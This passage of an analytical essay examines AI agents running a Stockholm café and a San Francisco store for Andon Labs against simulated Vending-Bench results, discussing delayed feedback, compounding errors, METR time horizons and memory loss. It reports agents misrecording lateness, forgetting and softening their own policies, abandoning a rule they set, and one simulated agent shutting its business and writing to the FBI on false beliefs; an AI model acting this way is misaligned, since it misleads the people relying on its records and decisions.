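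Reports from the spring seem to disagree about the café's finances. On 12 May, Landymore wrote in a headline that the agent was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). AP's figures fit a business with encouraging sales that is running out of cash. In its first weeks the café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Daily Sabah, which carried the same report, adds that much of the money went on one-time setup costs.

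Over about two months, the café paid its suppliers around $15,000 and took in around $9,000. If both sales figures are right, customers spent more in the first few weeks than in all the weeks that followed.

Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that, during a visit in June, a screen on the wall showed the balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March to 18,486 kronor. The starting sum is larger than AP's, possibly because the screen counted from a month before the opening and may include money Mona had spent by then.

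By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak believed the company wanted to compare how the two models managed a business. The new model was stricter, and checked supplies down to the box and whether staff had tried to sell customers a bun with their coffee. On the day of the visit, though, most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any. An Andon Labs employee who lived nearby handled the till and technical problems but rarely came in.

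The café was still losing money in the autumn. Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese report from the same month, describes one likely reason. Over the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food altogether, leaving only a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. This solved the waste problem but gave people less reason to visit. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Kenh14 wrongly dates the start of the experiment to June, so its account should be treated with some caution, but it fits the missing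 buns that Nextgov/FCW found.

### The same models in the simulator

GPT-5.5 is the most direct comparison because it has run both the café and a simulated business in Vending-Bench 2. In the simulator, it turned $500 into $7,524 on average over a year. In the café, the balance fell by 715 kronor, about $67, before lunch on the day Nextgov/FCW visited. But GPT-5.5 took over a business that had already spent most of its money, and it hadn't chosen the lease, staff or suppliers. Most of the 281,514 kronor gone by June was probably spent while Gemini was in charge.

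For the other deployments, the table uses a close relative of the model that ran the business.

| Business and model | Simulated result | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | $500 to $2,218 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first Vending-Bench) | About $1,000 to under $800 |
| Andon Market, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $500 to $8,018 (Claude Opus 4.6, Vending-Bench 2) | About $13,000 lost by late April |
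| Andon Café, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $500 to $5,478 (Gemini 3 Pro, Vending-Bench 2) | More than $16,000 of the budget gone by mid-May |
| Andon Café, GPT-5.5 | $500 to $7,524 (GPT-5.5, Vending-Bench 2) | Still losing money in June |

These substitutes are only a rough guide, because Opus 4.6 is larger than Sonnet 4.6 and a newer version can do worse than the one before it, as Opus 4.8 did. Even so, the pattern is clear. Models of roughly this ability multiply their money in the simulator, while the store and the café both lost a lot of money.

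### Why the comparison is unfair

The most obvious problem is fixed costs. Rent at Andon Market is about $247 a day, compared with $2 for the simulated machine. GPT-6 Astra has the best score in Vending-Bench 2, but its profit of about $15,000 in a simulated year would pay the store's rent for only two months. A model could trade as well in San Francisco as it does in the simulator and still run out of money. A store can sell much more than a vending machine, but only if the agent attracts far more customers, and a high score in the simulator doesn't show that it can.

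Andon Labs also made one of the most important decisions itself when it signed the lease on Andon Market before handing the space to Luna. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying it let the agent "do whatever it wanted with it", but Luna couldn't choose a cheaper location. If the rent is too high for a shop selling candles and board games, that is at least partly the company's mistake.

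The real and simulated results also measure different things. The screen in the café showed how much cash was left, so a 94% fall does not mean that 94% of the investment was lost. If Mona bought a refrigerator, the cash would fall by the full price, but the café would still own the refrigerator. Vending-Bench 2 also scores agents on cash, but they start with a working machine and have a year to earn back what they spend on stock. The café had to pay for its setup first, and the early reports covered only a few weeks of trading.

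A café is also harder to run than a vending machine. It needs staff even on quiet mornings, and it has to throw away unsold buns, whereas an unsold can of cola can be sold the next week. Model fees can be quite different too. A simulated year with Astra costs $810, or about $2.20 a day. If the café takes only $20 on a bad day and its model fees that day are also $20, the agent costs about nine times as much per day to run.

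Each real business is also a single case, whereas the simulated scores are averages of five runs, and those runs can differ widely. Nobody can rerun the café's first weeks to check whether Gemini's results were due to bad luck.

No one gave a human manager the same café, budget and instructions. Many new cafés lose money in their first months, so without that comparison there is no way to tell from the accounts how much of the loss came from having an AI agent in charge. An experienced manager would probably not have ordered eggs for a café without a stove, but might still have failed to cover the costs. A fair test would need several similar premises, with people running some and agents running the others.

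Other differences probably made the agents look better than they were. Many people came to see an AI running a shop, but according to Luna's post, curiosity brings customers in only once. An ordinary boutique selling the same candles without price tags would not have drawn those visitors. People also helped the agents with tasks from sorting out wages to fixing the till, and the accounts may leave that help out. Without the publicity and the help, the losses might have been larger.

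Andon Labs says the store is not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), Backlund says the goal is to understand how AI models behave. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except as marketing for Andon Labs. On either view, the company benefits from the shop even when it loses money, so it can keep the shop open long after an ordinary owner would have replaced the manager or closed. This could explain why the losses lasted so long, but not why the agents made bad purchases, since Andon Labs had told both of them to make a profit.

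### What the accounts can show

In two months, the café paid its suppliers about $6,000 more than it took from customers, so it would have lost cash even without rent or wages. Part of the difference was probably opening stock that it could still sell. But at fewer than ten sales a day, the café will take a long time to sell that stock, and some of the goods were useless from the start.

Sonnet 3.7 lost about a fifth of its money running the first office shop, mainly by selling things for less than they cost. This loss is also hard to attribute to the shop's set-up, which was close to the simulated business in size and in what it sold, and had no shop lease or permanent staff.

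The later office machines, however, mostly made money with real customers and real stock, so working in the real world doesn't necessarily make an agent lose money. Of the real businesses in 2025 and 2026, these machines were also the closest to what the simulator models, except that a human checked each purchase. The store and the café were so different from the simulated business that we can't use their losses to measure how much worse an agent performs simply because it has left the simulator.

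The accounts are even less useful for finding causes. If the café loses 715 kronor one morning, the cause could be a forgotten order, spoiled food, or two baristas with nobody to serve. To tell these apart, researchers need a record of what the agent knew when it made each decision. Mona's decision to stop buying pastries would have first appeared in the accounts as a saving. The loss of lunch customers would have appeared later, as a fall in sales that the end of summer could have caused just as easily.

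## Delayed feedback and accumulating errors

A loss that appears late, like the café's missing lunch customers, is hard for an agent to learn from and hard to use in training.

### What training can reward

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The method has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is badly defined or slow to confirm.

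*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

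Running a shop takes judgement, but delayed feedback also makes it difficult. There is a fairly definite right amount of cola to order, but the results of an order appear weeks later, mixed with the effects of the weather and other decisions. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result.

A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages and ends with a single bank balance. If training rewarded only that balance, every message in a good year would count as good, including an order for goods that never sold. It would take many simulated years to tell useful decisions from lucky ones. Rewarding each day's cash flow would give faster feedback, but it would teach the agent to stop buying stock, because the agent pays for stock before selling it.

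An agent that is already running a shop has the same problem. In the earlier cola example, a price of $2 earned $10 a day and a price of $2.40 earned $9.80. If customers come independently, daily sales typically vary by about three cans and daily profit by more than $3, which hides the 20-cent difference. The agent would have to try each price for about six and a half years before the difference reached two standard deviations, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

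Large mistakes show up much sooner. At $3 a can, sales would fall to 2.5 cans a day and profit to $5, and the agent could notice the drop after about four days at each price. So noisy feedback mostly hides pricing errors that cost little. It doesn't explain why Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss, since the agent could have compared the price with the invoice on the same day. Delay does the most harm when a decision has a large effect that comes late, as with Mona's pastries.

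### If every decision has to be right

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will make some on a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This could happen because the chance of success shrinks with each added decision. If an agent gets each decision right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of success over n decisions is pⁿ.

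| Accuracy per decision | Decisions before the chance of success falls to 50% | Chance of success over 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | almost none |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 5% |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | 74% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a short test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing quickly.

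The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never corrects them. None of these assumptions is quite true of a shop, but the formula is still a useful starting point because each one can be checked separately.

### Failure at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of decisions. METR pays skilled people to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length by how long these people take. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. These horizons measure how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent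 can run.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

chance of success = 0.5 ^ (length of task ÷ 50% horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, which is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32. Its 99% horizon would be about 52 seconds.

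The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. The newer models in the table below are further from it. The figures for the first three models come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview are also METR's.

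| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1 h 35 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1 h 54 min | 1 h 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate, which is still shorter than the prediction. Opus 4.5 was even further from it. On METR's older set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

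No single model's results rule out the constant rate. METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted value. For Opus 4.6 the interval ends at 170 minutes, well below the prediction, but its 50% horizon could be from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. However, the measured 80% horizon is below the prediction for all of the models, which would be odd if the only problem were noise.

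### Why the prediction fails

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

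On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next hour once it has got through the first hours of a task. An agent that ran a shop for a month without failing would therefore be fairly unlikely to fail later.

But the same curve appears if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and twenty hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes within a task. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the easy tasks keep its success rate up at longer lengths.

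Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it applies to METR's curves in general. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for every model in the table, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve. A failure rate that rises during each task can also produce it. We therefore can't conclude from the curve's shape that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

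Tasks that take people about the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solves about a third every time, fails another third every time, and has mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of that length were equally hard for it, its results would be mixed on most of them.

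The time a task takes people also seems to be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, the longer tasks would offer fifteen times as many chances to fail.

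Figures from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, they would have succeeded on about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they managed 35%. The kind of work mattered more than its length. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Programming can therefore be hard for agents, even though much of it can be tested automatically.

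### What a time horizon cannot tell a shopkeeper

METR warns against reading too much into these figures. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which affects the newest models most. A shop needs something like 99% reliability when it pays a supplier, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so a single broken task could distort the result. Ord notes that two curves fitting the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

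Time horizon estimates also change when researchers change the tasks or their estimates of how long people take to do them. METR (2026) reported that a new set of tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate hardly changed in any version of that analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon.

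METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with results that a program can check, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. The comparison with METR isn't exact, because an expert who knows the work may finish it much faster than the people METR hires. But even a tenfold difference in speed would not fully explain the gap Naam finds.

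It isn't clear how to measure the length of a task like running a shop. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, much of a year's restocking is a short task repeated every few days. It becomes a long task only where the decisions depend on each other, such as when Wednesday's order should take account of Monday's. So we can't conclude that an agent with a 12-hour horizon will fail on its second day in charge, or that one with a 2,000-hour horizon could run a shop for a year.

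### Errors that a shop survives

A shop can survive mistakes. If the agent orders too much cola, it can sell the extra cans the next week. An agent that made three mistakes in 3,000 decisions would fail a test that required perfection, but it might run a shop very well if it noticed each mistake quickly.

A simple model shows how much this matters. At each step, an agent with a correct picture of the business has a chance e of picking up a false belief or a bad plan. Once that has happened, it has a chance r per step of noticing and correcting the error, which is its recovery rate. Over a long run, the agent must leave the bad state as often as it enters it. If b is the share of time it spends there, then

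(1 − b) × e = b × r, which gives b = e ÷ (e + r)

The table uses an error rate of 0.001, or one error per thousand steps.

| Recovery rate per step | Average length of a bad spell | Long-run share of time in a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1% |
| 0.005 | 200 steps | 17% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 50% |

The agents in the top and bottom rows are equally careful, but the agent in the bottom row spends about fifty times as much of its time acting on a mistake. In a run of 3,000 steps that starts well, it would make fewer new errors, about 1.8 on average compared with 3. This is because it would spend 42% of the run still acting on old errors, so counting errors would make it look like the better manager.

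Delayed feedback makes it harder for an agent to recover from its errors. An agent can correct a wrong stock count with one tool call, if it thinks to make one. But a bad decision about what to sell may not become apparent for two weeks. Vending-Bench 2 runs at roughly 8 to 16 messages a day, so two weeks is between 115 and 230 steps. In that case, the agent can't do much better than the middle row of the table, however sensible it is.

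The early simulated runs looked more like the bottom row, or worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash took about 750 messages to discover that its business had not failed, and many other agents never recovered. Ord had also interpreted the constant failure rate as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, which he thought might mean that they correct themselves more often. But METR's human data combines people of different ability, which also produces a slower fall.

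Slow recovery also costs more where fixed costs are high. Two weeks without sales would cost the simulated vending machine $28 in fees, and Andon Market about $6,000 in rent and wages.

The model treats all errors as equally bad, but some can't be undone. Opus 4.8 could not get back the $9,000 it had paid for a "membership" by realising its mistake one step later. For payments like that, preventing the error matters more than recovering from it, and a single wrong decision can do as much damage as the formula for perfect performance assumes. Bankruptcy also ends the run, so the agent has no chance to recover.

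### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's error rate may also rise after it makes a mistake. A model works from a record of what it has done so far, and its basic training teaches it to continue text in the most likely way. If the record is full of mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation.

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

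The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the models being misled by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

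Length alone affected larger models much less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Asking models to check their own work didn't fully solve this problem, but removing the earlier history helped.

Models that reason at length before answering did far better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. A separate test measured how many additions a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one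 error in every 9,800 additions.

This fits some of what happened in Vending-Bench. The agent that closed its business and wrote to the FBI ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without this kind of extended reasoning, and each message built on the false claims in the one before. But extended reasoning doesn't seem to protect completely against such failures, because o3-mini reasons before it answers and still repeated the same faulty way of calling tools for about 1,300 messages.

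Evidence on newer models is less direct. Zhao looked at METR's repeated runs of the same tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of a certain length. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the agent will succeed on both of two attempts at a task a quarter of the time. That rises to half the time if it can always solve some tasks and never the others. Comparing the real figure with these two extremes shows how much of the failure comes from differences between tasks. With some further assumptions, Zhao could also estimate whether the failure rate rises or falls over the course of a task.

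Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, which include o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the results point to a rising rate, as they would if errors led to more errors. This is surprising for models that reason before they answer. The result is also fragile, because in METR's newer data the effect disappears for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Zhao adds that the rate may instead rise because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths and insert errors along the way, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their additions.

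Even a clear result on additions might not apply to an agent running a shop. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning of the thinking models and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong answers did no harm. The agent in a shop can't ignore its earlier messages. If it promised a customer six cans of Irn-Bru on Monday, its message may be the only record of that promise. If it wrote down the wrong number, then unlike the models in the addition task, it has no list of words from which to work out the right one.

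## Memory that does not last

An agent can keep a promise only if the promise is in its context window when it needs to act. The agent has to notice that something will matter later, write it down outside the context window, keep the note current, think to look it up, and apply what it finds. When Claudius told a customer who offered $100 for Irn-Bru that it would keep the request in mind, it may not have got past the first step, because saying so stores nothing outside the context window.

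If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would succeed 59% of the time. An agent that always wrote things down would still succeed only 66% of the time, because it could let its notes go out of date or never open them.

### How quickly a rule drops out of view

If a message and its tool result average 500 tokens together, the 69,000-token window in Vending-Bench 2 holds about 138 such pairs, or between 9 and 17 days of business. An agent running a real shop may fill the window faster because it also chats with staff and customers and watches security cameras.

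A harness that summarises old text instead of cutting it will keep some facts for longer. But a summary of a month of running a shop may well leave out a rule that nobody has broken yet.

### The attendance policy at Andon Market

Luna, the agent running Andon Market, wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the store had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, described in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and lateness after that could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Six days after writing the handbook, Luna hired a worker who was late for 17 of the 23 shifts with a recorded start time, according to Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l’agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026).

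Luna was lenient about the worker's lateness. When the worker wrote one morning that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and that the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The worker clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna logged only six of the worker's 17 late arrivals.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no earlier formal step on file. Staff then told it that the employee had already had formal conversations, including a written warning. After going through the whole record, Luna recommended dismissal. Besides lateness, the record showed that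 the employee had bought snacks on the company card despite a ban and had once left the shop floor without telling a colleague. Luna also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

Accounts differ on whether Luna itself had already warned the worker. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint and Assodigitale say it had issued no warnings. TechFeed adds that, in an earlier post, Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals under Luna and Mona, the café's agent, with no warning from either. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) says the earlier conversations with the worker happened offline, which would reconcile most of these accounts. If people from Andon Labs held those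 conversations in person and nobody recorded them where Luna could search, Luna could not have remembered them. But if The Next Web is right, Luna forgot its own warnings as well as its own policy.

The sources also disagree about which model Luna was running at the time. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran the store when it opened, but NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces a post in which Andon Labs says it was Opus 4.8. Andon Labs had already suspected that Opus 4.8 forgot too much in Vending-Bench 2.

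### Where the chain broke

Luna didn't write everything down, but the six late arrivals it logged were probably enough for a written warning. The policy required three within 30 days, and the worker was late almost every day.

Luna was worse at keeping the record current. The worker's message said they would arrive at 10:45, but they arrived 23 minutes later. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a similar case from July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, stopped replying, and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue". In both cases, Luna accepted the predicted arrival time and failed to treat the actual arrival as new information.

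Its friendly replies also made the record unclear, because the policy counts only unexcused lateness. An employee who hears "no problem at all" from the manager could fairly claim that the lateness was excused.

The most serious failure was that Luna didn't look for the handbook. The search found it, so the text had survived, but Luna was no longer aware of it. Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A human manager who has forgotten the details of a rule usually still knows that the rule exists, which is reason enough to open the file. If a model's context doesn't mention a handbook, a message about a late bus gives it little reason to search for one. Each late arrival also looks harmless by itself, and the policy depends on a count over 30 days, which no single message contains.

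This kind of forgetting is hard to recover from, because an agent that has lost a rule does not recognise when its decisions break that rule. In the earlier formula, e/(e + r), this pushes the recovery rate r towards zero.

Luna also had trouble applying the policy. With the handbook in front of it, Luna called a verbal warning the proportionate next step for someone who had been late 17 times, although the policy allowed a written warning after three. The handbook may have included a verbal stage that the press accounts leave out, but if it didn't, Luna remembered its rule and applied a softer one.

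### Seven models, one decision

Andon Labs saved Luna's state and had seven models decide, three times each, whether to dismiss someone. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that the much older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, Andon Labs tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of its runs.

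The replays tested judgement separately from recall, because all the models started from the same saved state and none had to remember a handbook over several weeks of trading. Most of them reached the same verdict as Luna, so the long delay probably had more to do with missing facts than with an unwillingness to fire people. Luna's move from a verbal warning to dismissal, once it learned of the earlier conversations, also suggests this.

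However, the staff supplied facts but also suggested an answer by asking whether the employee was really the right fit. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge" to reach a decision at all. If the replays included that nudge, they measured how models judge a case when their employer already seems to have doubts. A better control would put the handbook and the attendance record in the context and ask only what to do about the next late arrival.

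Three replays per model is also very few, since a model that would recommend dismissal 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing so in all three. Luna had failed to find the handbook unprompted, and the test can't show which of the seven models would have found it without prompting. Testing that would require each model to run a store for weeks.

Luna could be quick and strict, although a colleague of the dismissed worker described it to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". When the dismissed worker wrote that they were heading out during a shift, Luna told them to stop and come straight back, checked the front-door camera, and reported an empty shop with its door open. One message and one picture contained everything it needed. The comparison isn't perfect, since Andon Labs had already approved the dismissal by then and Luna's notes mentioned it. Still, the incident suggests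 that Luna could act on what it saw, so it was not simply passive, but that it was much worse at acting on a pattern spread over weeks.

The search for a replacement also tested whether models apply what they remember. One applicant had a history of frequent job changes and other warning signs, but the agent recommended hiring them in all 21 replays across the models. When Andon Labs brought up the dismissed worker's problems, the agent decided to check references first in 18 of 21 replays. Luna then failed to reach any of the references, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway, and recommended hiring again. The agent made the same recommendation in 17 of 21 replays. Reminding the models of a bad experience produced a sensible rule, but most of them set it aside when it became inconvenient, which a better memory would not have prevented.

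### Gloves and napkins

In Stockholm, Mona kept ordering gloves and napkins that the café had already bought. Andon Labs said this happened because the earlier orders had left the context window. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that the company also considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes. The day after the San Francisco store opened, for example, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

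Repeat orders are a simpler failure than the attendance case because avoiding them doesn't require interpreting a policy or weighing a worker's good and bad qualities. Searching the café's email for "gloves" would presumably have found the last order. But a café always needs gloves, and an agent that no longer sees any trace of the last order has no reason to search for it.

The agent in Vending-Bench is better protected against this mistake because it can request an exact stock count. Mona had to rely on its own records or ask the baristas.

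Mona may have ordered too many gloves because it forgot its earlier orders, or because it overestimated how fast a small café uses them. The agent's logs could show which explanation is right. If Mona had forgotten, its reasoning before each new order would not mention the previous one, and the orders would tend to be further apart than the time its context window covered. If it had remembered but misjudged how many gloves the café needed, its reasoning would mention the ones already in storage.

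### Memory size in the first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson had already tested in simulation whether a larger context window would help, and GPT-4o mini did worse with one. They also compared when each agent's context window filled up with when its business broke down, and found no clear correlation. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia* reports that the breakdowns occurred regardless of window size.

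In the experiment, failures did not become more common soon after the window filled up, and a larger window did not reduce them. This suggests that agents were not failing because old text had dropped out. It also fits the best-known breakdowns, in which the agent misunderstood a delivery email that it could still read. A larger window may even have done harm by keeping the agent's earlier mistakes in view, as in Sinha and colleagues' addition task.

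The result is weaker evidence about forgetting in a real store than it seems. Losing a fact does no damage until the agent needs it, which may be weeks later. Luna's handbook could have dropped out of the context window in April without causing trouble until somebody overslept in May. Such a variable delay would hide the correlation even if forgetting caused many of the failures.

The memory-size test also used a single small model that is now very old, and a weak model may have trouble using extra text that would help a stronger one. Running a vending machine requires little long-term memory, because the agent can check stock and cash at any time and has no employees whose attendance it must track. The experiment is good evidence that early agents could fail without forgetting anything, but it does not show that forgetting is harmless.

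### What happens in a long context

Other researchers have tested memory with tasks that have a known right answer, which makes it easier to see which step fails.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find one sentence hidden in a long text when the question shared almost no words with it. The sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the thirteen models fell below half of their short-text scores.

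The attendance case has the same difficulty. "I'll be there at 10:45" shares no words with a rule about unexcused late arrivals, so the agent has to make the connection itself. The test was easier than Luna's job in one respect, because a question prompts the model to look for something.

Even when a model can find the right text, it may use it less well if the input is long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, programming and questions about texts. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. They still did worse when the added text was only blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Having the model repeat the relevant facts just before solving the problem helped. Andon Labs similarly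 had Luna fetch the handbook right before the decision, which may have improved its judgement as well as its recall.

*LongMemEval* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, is closer to everyday work and has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Some require the model to combine facts from several conversations, and others require it to use the latest version of a fact that has changed. Commercial assistants and long-context models lost about 30% in accuracy when they had to remember information across many conversations.

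Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) reused some of these questions in *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma. They gave models either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did clearly better with the short version, although the long one contained the same answers. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for retrieving selected pieces of text, but Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

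These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact numbers aren't reliable for the models that run shops now. The best current agents trade steadily in Vending-Bench 2, which suggests that they cope fairly well with losing old text. The studies still help explain why an agent can fail to follow a rule that is in its files, or even in its context window.

### Why the model does not learn from the shop

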